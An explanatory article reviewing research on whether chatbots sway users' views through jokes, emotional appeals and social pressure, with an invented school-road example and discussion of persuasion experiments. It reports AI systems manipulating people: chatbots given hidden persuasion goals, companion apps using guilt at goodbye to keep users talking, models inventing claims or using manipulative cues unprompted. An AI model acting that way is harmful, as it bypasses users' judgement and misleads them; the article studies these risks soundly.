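# Humour, emotional appeal and social pressure as ways a chatbot might sway users' views

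## How jokes, feelings and group pressure can change a view

Persuasion is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Chatbots converse in ordinary language and now run on large language models, which learn to write from enormous quantities of text. They can try to persuade a user by giving reasons, making the user laugh, frightening or shaming the user, or saying that everyone else already agrees. Psychologists studied all of these methods for decades before chatbots could hold a conversation, and most research on AI persuasion borrows their theories and their way of measuring a change of mind.

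In an invented example, a town council wants to close the road outside a primary school to cars for half an hour each morning and afternoon. A resident who drives that way to work asks a chatbot about the plan, and somebody has instructed the chatbot to argue for it. Its plainest reply gives evidence from a six-week trial, in which traffic at the gate fell by half and the detour added two minutes to drivers' trips. Three other versions start with the same evidence, then one adds a joke, one an appeal to feelings and one group pressure.

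- A joke: "Two minutes is also about how long it takes to admit that the song on the radio won't get better." This tells the resident nothing about the road. It might improve her mood, make the chatbot more likeable, or take her mind off the detour.
- An appeal to fear and guilt: "Picture the morning a driver glances at a phone. Could you face those parents, knowing you'd wanted to save two minutes?" This adds an unpleasant feeling and offers support for the closure as the way out of it. It also implies that a collision is likely enough to worry about, without giving a number.
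- A claim about the neighbours: "Most people on your street already back the closure." This adds a hint about who is right, and another about how she will look if she disagrees.

### Thinking hard and thinking little

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in the early 1980s, is one of the most widely used accounts of what such additions do. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the substance of an issue. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) explain that how much a person elaborates depends on whether she wants to think about the message and whether she is able to. The resident who drives past the school every day has a motive that someone across town lacks, but she may be less able to think about the message if she is reading it on her phone with a child pulling at her sleeve.

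When motivation and ability are both high, persuasion takes what the theory calls the central route. The person thinks about the message, and her attitude (her overall evaluation of the plan) shifts according to whether her thoughts are mostly favourable. This explains why people can learn a message thoroughly without agreeing with it, or agree with it without ever learning its details, which had puzzled earlier researchers. When motivation or ability is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, and her attitude depends instead on something simple, such as a pleasant mood, an expert's name or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most readers are somewhere between them. Attitudes that people have thought through tend to last longer, stand up better to opposing messages and predict behaviour better.

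A good mood can change a view in different ways, depending on how much thought a person gives the message. *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) describes a 1993 experiment in which people saw a pen advertisement during either a humorous or a neutral television programme. The experimenters told some viewers that they could choose a free pen at the end, which gave them a reason to pay attention to the advert. Others expected to choose a coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like the pen more. It put viewers in a good mood, which biased the thinking of those expecting a pen by making their thoughts about it more favourable. For the less attentive viewers expecting coffee, the mood acted as a simple cue and increased liking directly, not through their thoughts. Researchers could not have distinguished these two effects by asking only how much viewers liked the pen.

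This bias depends on what the message is about. In a 1994 study that Petty and Briñol also review, happiness made careful thinkers more receptive to a message about a policy's benefits, but less receptive to one about the harm of not adopting it. A joke might therefore make the chatbot more persuasive when it promises a calmer school gate and less persuasive when it warns of an accident.

Mood can also change how much a person thinks about a message, mainly when nothing else has already determined this. Happy people often examine a message less closely than sad people do. But they may examine it more closely when it is cheerful and agreeable, perhaps because people in a good mood avoid whatever might spoil it. Experimenters test for close reading by giving some participants strong arguments and others weak ones. If both groups end up about equally convinced, they probably weren't weighing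 the arguments. A person who is thinking hard may also consider whether the feeling itself is a reason to accept the message, which is roughly how a successful appeal to fear works.

This theory is flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact. It makes predictions that could easily prove wrong only when experimenters control how much people think, as they did in the pen study by changing the gift. The chatbot experiments below vary what the chatbot does but don't control how much the user thinks, so they test the theory only indirectly.

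Applying the model to chatbots also requires care because its two routes describe how readers process a message. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, places human persuasion nearer the peripheral route, for its emotion, testimony and social pressure, and language models nearer the central one, for their logic and evidence. That is a reasonable way to sort messages, but it doesn't show how readers process them. Petty and Briñol note in their 2008 article that people who are not thinking much may simply count arguments, so adding weak ones helps, while people who weigh the arguments find a case less convincing when it includes weak ones. A chatbot can produce a long list of facts in seconds. If longer lists persuade more people, users may have weighed the facts or may have been impressed by the number of them.

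Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, argues that conversation itself pushes people towards the central route, because a user has to put a view into words and respond to objections. If so, a chatbot should be rather poor at swaying users through cues alone, at least while they are doing some of the talking.

### Arguing back

The resident may read that the detour takes two minutes and immediately think of the level crossing, where it takes ten. Psychologists call it counterarguing when people come up with objections to a message while receiving it. They usually measure it by asking people to list their thoughts straight after the message, then counting the objections. People also resist by rehearsing the reasons for their existing view, criticising the source or just getting annoyed.

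Petty and Briñol (2008) explain that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive, because it disrupts the favourable thoughts they would have prompted, and weak arguments more persuasive, because it disrupts objections. Whether jokes distract people in this way is an open question.

People also respond differently once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of followers who begin to question an influencer's recommendation after learning that it was paid for. For a chatbot, the equivalent of that payment is a hidden instruction to persuade. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told their models to get participants to sign a petition without revealing the attempt to persuade them. A user who thinks the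 chatbot is a neutral source of information has less reason to be sceptical.

Some people try to argue against a message, find that they can't, and change their minds. A chatbot differs most from a leaflet here, because it can answer the resident's objection about the level crossing if she types it in.

### What other people think

The claim about the neighbours could work in two ways, and the standard terms for them come from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. The paper defines informational influence as influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform with another's "positive expectations", meaning expectations that bring good feeling when met and alienation when not. The influence is informational if the resident reasons that her neighbours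 know the road and are probably right, and normative if she pictures the looks she will get at the school gate.

Informational and normative influence usually occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard pointed out, but either can occur alone. A person can say things she doesn't believe in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to please him. The two may also affect later beliefs differently. According to a textbook chapter, *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, whereas people yield to normative influence in order to belong.

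Normative influence needs an audience, or at least a group that the person cares about. When Deutsch and Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing wrong answers from others, the students copied fewer errors if they answered anonymously, and about twice as many if they were competing for a prize as a group. A private conversation with a chatbot is therefore an odd setting for group pressure, since no neighbour is watching. Whether people care about the chatbot's own approval is a question for experiments on conformity to machines. Informational influence still works in private, but the information is only as reliable as the chatbot's claim, and the resident has relied on false evidence if the chatbot invented the majority on her street.

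*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can inspect and reject. The paper counts appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and pressure to conform among its manipulative cues, but not jokes. Philosophers dispute where the line falls, and a list of tactics can't settle it, because an appeal to fear may be in proportion to the danger and pressure to conform may rest on a true statement about the neighbours.

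### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments with chatbots follow the same plan. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of those described here, 76,977 British adults first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model arguing for one side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. A computer assigned people to groups at random, so that the groups would differ only by chance in age, politics or stubbornness.

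The control group is there because ratings drift on their own. People answer a little differently the second time, and the act of thinking about a topic might move them. What the control group does in the meantime varies from study to study:

- Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave it a chat with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.
- Sheen, whose chatbot argued for a legal market in kidneys, had it write a paragraph on the participant's own view of the matter. That group's attitudes barely moved, which suggests that reflection alone was not doing the work.
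- Akbulut and colleagues gave it static cards that already favoured one side.

If a study compares people who talk to the chatbot with people who read slanted cards, it measures what the conversation adds to reading them. The effect will usually look smaller than if the comparison group had chatted about sweeteners, even if the chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose researchers test the school road on three groups of residents, with these invented average ratings of support:

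| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat (control) | 50 | 51 |
| Evidence | 50 | 59 |
| Evidence plus the joke | 50 | 60 |

The evidence group rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion, so the effect of the evidence version is 59 minus 51, or 8 percentage points (pp). To compare this with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. The version with the joke has an effect of 9 points, or 0.36 SD. The joke itself added 1 point (60 minus 59), or 0.04 SD, although a headline writer could truthfully claim that a joking chatbot shifted opinion by 9 points.

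Throughout this subject, the effect a tactic adds to a conversation is much harder to measure than the effect of the conversation as a whole. With an SD of 25, and looking only at the final ratings, a study needs roughly 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point effect by the usual statistical standard. For a 1-point effect, it needs nearly 10,000 in each. Adjusting for the first ratings lowers both numbers, though the second generally stays in the thousands. Sheen's chatbot argued in four styles, one of them emotional and one built on stories, with between 115 and 130 people hearing each. A study with groups of that size can show that the chatbot moved opinion, but it can't rank the styles unless the differences between them are large.

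Relative percentages can mislead. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with the model GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, a difference of 2.94 points on the scale. Effects reported in standard deviations (SD) can also mislead, because a shift of the same number of points looks bigger in a sample whose opinions were close together to begin with.

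For behavioural outcomes, such as signing a petition, percentage points measure the difference in the share of people who act, rather than movement along a scale. If 30% of the control group sign and 42% of the persuaded group do, the effect is 12 points. Akbulut and colleagues instead report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so 1.0 would mean no difference. In this example the odds ratio is about 1.7 (42/58 divided by 30/70), although the share of people who signed is only 1.4 times as large.

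### Assigned tactics and observed tactics

Researchers can study a tactic by instructing the chatbot to use it with people chosen at random, or by letting the chatbot talk and then searching the transcripts for the tactic. The second method gives much weaker evidence about whether the tactic changes people's views.

If the chatbot in the school-road case starts with evidence and turns to guilt only when a resident remains unconvinced, guilt will appear mostly in conversations that were already failing. A researcher who reads the transcripts will then find less persuasion where the chatbot used guilt, even if every appeal to guilt helped a little. Tactics can also look more effective than they are. Interested users stay longer, which leaves room for more tactics of every kind, and their interest may be what made them persuadable.

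Akbulut and colleagues found that, in their transcripts, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging outsiders and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. They did not assign individual cues at random, and they presented these correlations as exploratory, without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the results do not show that appeals to guilt backfire. They did randomly assign the model's instructions, telling it to use manipulative cues with some participants and giving it only a goal to pursue with others, so comparing these groups can support a causal claim.

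In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight instructions to each conversation. One instruction was to tell stories, another was to show that other people agree, and another was to supply facts. The team compared whole instructions because those were what they had randomly assigned. But an instruction changes more than one thing. A model instructed to tell stories may also write more or less, and the number of checkable facts in the conversations differed between instructions. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything an instruction changes. In the 2026 petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had experienced, and each strategy scored highest on the reaction it was meant to produce, including emotion. This confirms that the emotional instruction stirred feeling, but not that the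 feeling made people sign.

The four versions of the school-road example can be compared cleanly only because each stops after one message. Once the resident has laughed at the joke or taken offence at the attempt to make her feel guilty, she writes a different reply and gets a different answer. By the third turn, even the evidence differs between the conversations.

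## Three views of how much these routes matter

Even researchers who broadly agree on how to measure a change of mind disagree about what causes it. Some think facts account for most of a chatbot's influence and jokes, fear and group pressure add little. Others think feeling and attachment matter most in choices that opinion surveys don't cover, such as whether to spend money or keep talking to a companion chatbot (one used as a friend or partner). A third group doubts that any of these methods matters much yet, because few people have conversations in which a chatbot could use them.

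The groups holding these views overlap. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin gathered much of the evidence for the first view, later helped show where it stops applying, and had already stated the main idea of the third.

### Facts do most of the work

The case for facts has two premises. A chatbot can find and phrase relevant claims far faster than a person can, and people revise their opinions when they get new information, even if it is unwelcome to their side. If both are true, the chatbot that fits the most relevant claims into a conversation will usually be the most persuasive. Telling a chatbot to appeal to the user's values could make it less persuasive by crowding out evidence. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some instructions of this kind did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

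This view reached a wide audience in December 2025, when *Science* published those experiments and *Nature* published a study by Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a short notice of the *Nature* paper, quotes its conclusion that such conversations "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand, a senior author of both papers, said the results went against the common belief that political opinions rarely change.

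Two outside researchers told the magazine they welcomed this. Ethan Porter, who studies misinformation and politics at George Washington University, said the papers contradicted the most pessimistic accounts, in which people reject any fact that clashes with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies found it encouraging that evidence persuaded people more than emotion or group loyalty did. But she warned that people "are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

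The best support for the premise about speed comes from a contest between AI models and champion debaters, reported by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models won, but their lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared when the researchers held the models to human message lengths and typing speeds. Participants who met these restricted models also gave them lower ratings, and ratings of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as ratings of how well they felt understood. This fits the view that information matters more than warmth, though warmth may also matter, since both ratings fell.

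Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, and say their data can't separate them. If the chatbot gives the resident a dozen claims about the school road, each might persuade her a little. Or the list might happen to include the one claim she cares about, perhaps about fumes in the playground. Or the length of the list might impress her, in which case the facts work as a peripheral cue. One result counts mildly against this last explanation. Views formed with little thought usually fade sooner, but when the researchers contacted participants again months later, the models had kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders had.

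Accuracy is a harder problem for anyone who finds this view reassuring. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Rand's explanation is that a model told to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts "grasping at straws". Other commentators on the December papers took up the same worry:

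- Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, points out that the democratic ideal of yielding to the better argument requires reliable information about many positions.
- Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whom Nature Asia (2025) quotes, warned that chatbots can spread more errors on one side than the other even under instructions to be truthful.
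- The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asked, in the Scientific American article, how anyone would detect a model that its makers had designed to promote an antidemocratic ideology.

A theoretical version of the view doesn't depend on these experiments. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was very good at finding such actions could be extremely persuasive without tricks. This sets a minimum for how persuasive an honest AI might become, but doesn't settle how much dishonesty could add.

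The strongest evidence against the view would be a chatbot that became clearly more persuasive by adding emotion while making the same claims. Most existing experiments can't provide that comparison because the number of claims also varied. The view may also hold less well for actions than for opinions. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instruction to supply facts about the issue, among the best at changing opinions, was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign.

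### Feeling and attachment matter outside opinion surveys

Researchers who take the second view can accept that facts move people's ratings of a policy. They all assume, though they don't form a school of thought, that such ratings are a poor place to look for the influence that worries them. Someone who is choosing a product, recovering from a quarrel or trying to end a conversation has more at stake than someone rating a tax proposal for a survey. In those situations, the chatbot may also have an aim that the user doesn't know about.

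*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) starts from the business model of companion apps, which earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. All three grow with the time users spend. Many users say goodbye before closing the app, as they would to a person, and politeness then works against their wish to leave. The goodbye also signals to the app exactly when it is about to lose their attention. The paper uses "emotional manipulation" for messages sent at this point that stir a specific feeling, such as guilt or fear of missing out, and are meant to override the decision to go, such as "You're leaving already?"

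In the experiments, such messages kept people talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A survey of opinions could miss this effect entirely, because a user might stay for another ten minutes and like the app less without believing anything new.

Personal decisions are the concern of Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They reason that people trust an AI's apparent objectivity about money, while insecurity and peer pressure give it a hold over them in emotional matters. Their experiment supports only part of the second view. Participants chose harmful options more often after talking to an agent with a hidden aim than after talking to a neutral one, but giving the agent a list of psychological tactics added little. So the study is better evidence that people are exposed when they ask for personal advice than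 that emotional tactics are what moves them. (The agent without the list was still free to use such tactics, which blurs the comparison.)

Vulnerable users are central to this view, but its evidence barely covers them. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might put them at risk of distress and used hypothetical decisions. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings their experiments did not cover. Researchers have a duty to protect lonely or distressed people from manipulative chatbots in a study, so they cannot measure how strongly such people would respond.

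The second view also has a moral side. Akbulut, Laura Weidinger and their co-authors at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm, which is trying to bypass a person's judgement, from outcome harm, which occurs if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. If the chatbot's appeal to guilt was meant to stop the resident thinking, whoever designed it has wronged her even if her opinion of the road closure didn't change. The distinction is also practical, because a developer can check a model for manipulative replies before releasing it but can't observe the harm to its users until afterwards.

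Experiments could undermine the empirical half of this view by showing that emotional tactics are no better than facts at getting people to act, or that users who have known a chatbot for months are no easier to influence than new users. The moral half can't be refuted by experiment, so a critic would have to argue that some of these tactics do respect a person's judgement.

### Few users have the conversation

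Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. The experiments avoid the first obstacle by paying people to talk to a chatbot.

Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, against $100 by traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. Simon presents this as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. However, the saving is only between a quarter and about a half, because reaching voters still costs money even when a language model writes the arguments almost for free.

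Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, argue that a person must first receive a message and then accept it. In ordinary use, receiving it depends on how often conversations give the chatbot an opening and how often the chatbot uses it. Survey experiments guarantee both. In ordinary use, people seldom raise politics. The paper cites an analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026. People who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

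A company that wanted more influence could have its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder. Either would make the attempt easier to notice, and users who notice may leave.

The 0.5 per cent figure is a share of conversations, not of people. Someone who has 200 conversations a year would, at that rate, have one about elections. Exposure also can't be the whole explanation. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, even participants who received the hidden arguments changed their views much less than those who had one openly persuasive conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak form of argument.

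Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in politics and finds few signs of them. In one American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026, only 1.7 per cent of the people targeted replied, which is direct evidence that getting voters' attention is a problem. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet their opponents did better than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because too many other things affect an election for its result to show whether the advertisements helped a little, and because advertisements aren't conversations.

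Supporters of the third view would have to revise it if people began asking chatbots for political advice much more often, or if a hidden campaign produced large shifts during ordinary use. Velez and colleagues allow for the first possibility and note that even small effects could matter in a close election.

### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the views address different questions. The first is mainly about what changes opinions during a conversation, and the third is mainly about how many such conversations take place. Hackenburg and colleagues hold both views. Their 2025 paper calls people's willingness to sustain long political discussions a critical bottleneck, and their 2026 contest paper adds that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness.

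A weak average effect also doesn't rule out a strong effect on some people. Suppose an appeal to guilt moves one resident in 20 by 20 points and has no effect on the other 19. The average effect is 1 point, too small for most studies to detect. One researcher could fairly report that guilt adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, while another worries with good reason about the residents it does move.

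Chatbots also have far more chances to influence people's personal finances than their opinions on abortion. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, everyday money and work came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Companion chatbots have even more chances to influence users, because people use them for the conversation itself. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more than brief messages from strangers do, and that AI could therefore have a large effect without superhuman skill if people spend enough time with it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts building relationships and shaping a person's identity as persuasion, which a ten-minute debate about policy hardly tests. We can therefore infer little about companion chatbots from the evidence that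 political persuasion rarely reaches people.

### What still divides them

Five disagreements remain after these allowances, and evidence could narrow each of them.

- Does feeling add anything once the facts are there? Supporters of the first view expect little difference between two chatbots that make the same claims if one of them also stirs guilt or hope. Jokes belong under this question too, although all three groups have paid them little attention.
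- Is getting people to act a different task from changing their opinions? If it is, a ranking of tactics by their effect on opinion could be a poor guide to which ones make people sign, give or buy.
- Can a machine exert social pressure? The account of guilt at goodbye assumes that people feel some obligation to a chatbot, even with nobody else watching.
- Do models use these tactics without instructions to do so? Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues even when they had not asked for them, but they had still given the model a hidden goal. An ordinary request for advice contains no such goal.
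- Do laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life? Paid attention probably inflates the effect of a single conversation, whereas a study that lasts a few minutes can't capture trust that builds up over months.

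## Whether humour makes a message more persuasive

Psychologists have tested for decades whether humour makes messages more persuasive, mostly with advertisements, speeches and television comedy, and have found that on average it helps a little. No published randomised experiment appears to have tested whether jokes make a chatbot better at changing political or moral opinions, so any answer about chatbots has to rely on research on other media and on chatbot studies that measured other outcomes.

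### How a joke could help

A joke attracts attention, which is very useful to an advertiser whose audience is looking at something else. This should matter less for a chatbot, because the resident in the school-road example is already reading its replies. A joke might still keep her talking longer, leaving room for more arguments, though people may not need much encouragement to stay. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could collect their fee after two turns of political discussion, yet they stayed for seven on average.

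People also tend to like someone who makes them laugh, and to be more receptive to someone they like. A joke can put them in a good mood, which helped persuade viewers in the pen experiment whether or not they were paying close attention.

Another explanation, specific to humour, is that getting a joke takes mental effort that people could otherwise use to argue against the message. In the account psychologist Jerry Suls proposed in 1972, they first notice that something doesn't fit, then find a second meaning that makes it fit. Someone who hears that a bicycle can't stand up by itself because it is "two-tired" has to hear "too tired" as well and connect the two. If this explanation is right, a joke should be most useful just before a claim that the audience would otherwise reject.

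The effort explanation fits television better than chat, because a comedian's next line arrives while viewers are still working out the last one. In a chat, the resident can finish laughing, reread the claim about the detour and type her objection.

### How a joke could get in the way

When a message is funny, people may also decide that the speaker was only joking and give the point little weight, a response researchers call discounting.

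Discounting is easy to mistake for successful distraction, because people who dismiss a message as a joke don't bother to argue with it either. Suppose the resident raises no objection to the two-minute detour. She may have been too busy getting the joke to question the claim, or she may have decided that the chatbot wasn't serious, in which case the claim had no effect on her. An experiment that finds fewer objections after a joke therefore doesn't by itself show that the joke persuaded anyone.

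Dannagal Young, who studies political comedy, tested the effect of humour in 2008 with jokes from late-night television. Some participants saw the jokes, others saw the same material rewritten to be unfunny, and everyone then listed their thoughts. The blog post *Does humor mentally disarm us?* (2011) quotes her finding that humour reduced critical scrutiny of the arguments, in part because people discounted what they had heard, which should make a message less persuasive.

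The same person can argue less with a funny message and still discount it more. When 212 undergraduates read monologues by the comedian Bill Maher, greater humour went with more liking for Maher, closer reading and fewer counterarguments, but also with more discounting. Another 204 undergraduates read funnier or more serious versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. They discounted the funnier versions more, although they read them about as carefully as the serious ones. The funnier versions were no more persuasive at first, but their influence had grown after a week.

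Psychologists call such a delayed gain a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message for longer than they remember their reason for dismissing it. The resident might dismiss a quip about the detour in March, but by April recall only that the detour takes two minutes. Researchers first looked for the effect with untrustworthy sources, where readers forget who made the claim, whereas with humour they would forget that the claim was made as a joke.

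Jokes can make the speaker seem insincere, but they can also make the problem itself seem less serious. *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) examined this second effect in public-service advertising, including mock advertisements against texting while driving. In all four studies, humour trivialised the serious message, even when the joke fell flat. Funnier advertisements were better liked, and better-liked advertisements were more persuasive, so a very funny one could make up for trivialising the message, but an unfunny one could not.

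Schiro concluded that humour may still be worth using, because people share funny advertisements, which spreads the message further. That advantage mostly disappears in a private conversation with a chatbot. The risk that humour will trivialise the message remains, and it is probably greatest when the chatbot is warning of a danger, such as a collision at the school gate.

### What the experiments with people found

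*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest summary. This meta-analysis pools the results of 89 earlier studies and reports each effect as a correlation, r, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The last column below converts these into SD effects, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | r | Approximate SD effect |
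|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | 0.18 |

An effect of 0.24 standard deviations on attitudes is small. If you picked one person at random from the humour group and one from the comparison group, the person from the humour group would hold the more favourable attitude about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if humour had no effect.

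An effect of 0.24 SD would still be a large addition to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In the school-road example, where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, it equals 6 points. Whole conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by only about 10 points in the 2025 experiments. Published effects also tend to be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. For chatbots, 0.24 SD is therefore better treated as a generous guess.

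The gap between knowledge and attitudes makes sense if people discount only part of a joke. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, point out that many jokes open with a true statement and then turn it into something absurd. Their example is a 2016 joke by the talk-show host Conan O'Brien, who reported that Donald Trump had dropped to second place in a national poll, then added that he was still first among Germans of the 1930s. A viewer could dismiss the punchline and still learn about the poll. Similarly, the resident might remember the two-minute detour without liking the closure any more.

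Walter and colleagues also found that people who were highly involved with a subject responded better to humour related to the message than to unrelated humour, which fits the view that they were thinking about the content. On this evidence, a resident who drives past the school daily would respond better to a joke about the queue at the gate than to one about something else. Humour helped most at a moderate intensity and less when it was weaker or stronger. The pooled studies did not support a sleeper effect, which makes the delayed gain in the Chris Rock experiment look less dependable.

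In advertising research, by contrast, the funnier an advertisement is, the more people like the brand, with no sign of a peak. Schiro's results likewise suggest that very funny messages do better than mildly funny ones. Advertising may differ because a soft-drink advertisement has no serious point for a joke to obscure, although that can't explain Schiro's findings about road safety. No one has yet established how funny a message needs to be.

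The same advertising research, which pools 369 correlations, also casts doubt on two of the proposed mechanisms. Humour gets attention, puts people in a better mood and makes them like the advertisement. It also increases their intention to buy and their liking for the brand, the latter by about half as much as their liking for the advertisement. But there is no evidence that it reduces people's negative thoughts, as the effort explanation predicts, or makes them like the advertiser more, and it lowers the advertiser's credibility. Good feeling seems to explain the gains better than less scrutiny does.

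Lower credibility could reduce a chatbot's influence, which depends partly on users believing its facts. A shopper can enjoy a silly biscuit advertisement without trusting the company, but the resident has to decide whether to believe the figures from the road trial. That would be harder if the source seemed less credible.

Political satire bears more directly on the opinions that concern researchers on AI persuasion, but it has done no better at persuading people. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 7,469 participants, found that it had no general persuasive advantage. The studies covered both gentle (Horatian) and angrier (Juvenalian) satire. In *Humor Works in Funny Ways*, LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues had proposed that gentle satire invites people to discount the message, while biting satire uses up the mental effort they need to examine it. They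 tested this with animated cartoons and clips from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*. If they are right, averaging across all satire may hide a difference between the two kinds.

### Who laughs, and what the studies measured

An average effect also conceals differences between audiences. Nicholas Carcioppolo, who studies persuasion at the University of Miami, sorted people by whether they favoured a recommended behaviour and whether that attitude came from their values. Gutierrez (2026), in *Understanding the many uses of humor*, describes the four groups that resulted:

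- "Identifiers" favour the behaviour because of their values. They found the humorous messages funniest, but would probably have acted anyway.
- "Reasoners" favour it without caring very much, and may need only a nudge.
- "Compliers" are against it, though not for reasons of principle, and may give way to social pressure.
- "Differentiators" oppose it because of their values. They found the messages least funny and could take a joke as a personal attack.

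Participants saw social media advertisements that contained a joke mocking people who ignored the advice, a joke that mocked no one, or no joke. For flu vaccination, the mocking headline was "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy", a reference to a conspiracy theory about vaccines. Carcioppolo concluded that such humour is a poor way to change differentiators, and that the two groups in the middle are the ones worth targeting.

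People who found an advertisement funny also had more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions to act. But in the four groups, those who already agreed were the ones who found the advertisements funny, so agreement may have caused the amusement rather than humour persuading people.

The design of humour experiments limits what they can show about how humour persuades. Miczo and Zhao reviewed 34 experiments published since 2008, excluding those on advertising. Only five measured whether people felt amused or otherwise happier after the joke, so the rest can't show that humour persuades by improving people's mood. Twenty-three measured how funny people found the joke, which is a judgement rather than a feeling, and ten measured neither. Only about one in five used a theory of humour.

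The materials are also a problem, because 15 of the 34 experiments used existing content from traditional media, such as television clips. A clip from a comedy programme differs from a news report in its presenter, its pace and often its studio laughter, so any difference in persuasion may not be due to the jokes. The most common types of humour were satire and humour that belittles someone, neither of which is much like a mild remark about a car radio.

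### What joking chatbots have changed

Amusing users, being liked by them, holding their interest and changing their minds are separate stages, and a chatbot can succeed at one without reaching the next. Studies of humorous chatbots have found effects at several of these stages, but none measured whether jokes changed a political or moral view.

Chatbots no longer have much trouble being funny. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), people rated captioned images for how funny, creative and shareable they were. Memes that a language model made alone got better average ratings than those people made, with or without its help, mainly because its jokes about work were rated higher. The study measured the average quality of a particular kind of joke, and the raters weren't in a conversation or being persuaded of anything.

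Believing that a joke comes from a machine doesn't seem to make it less funny either. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed Mandarin puns to 57 people. Some thought the puns came from an AI companion and others thought they came from a person, although the same computer program delivered them to everyone. The two groups found the puns about equally funny.

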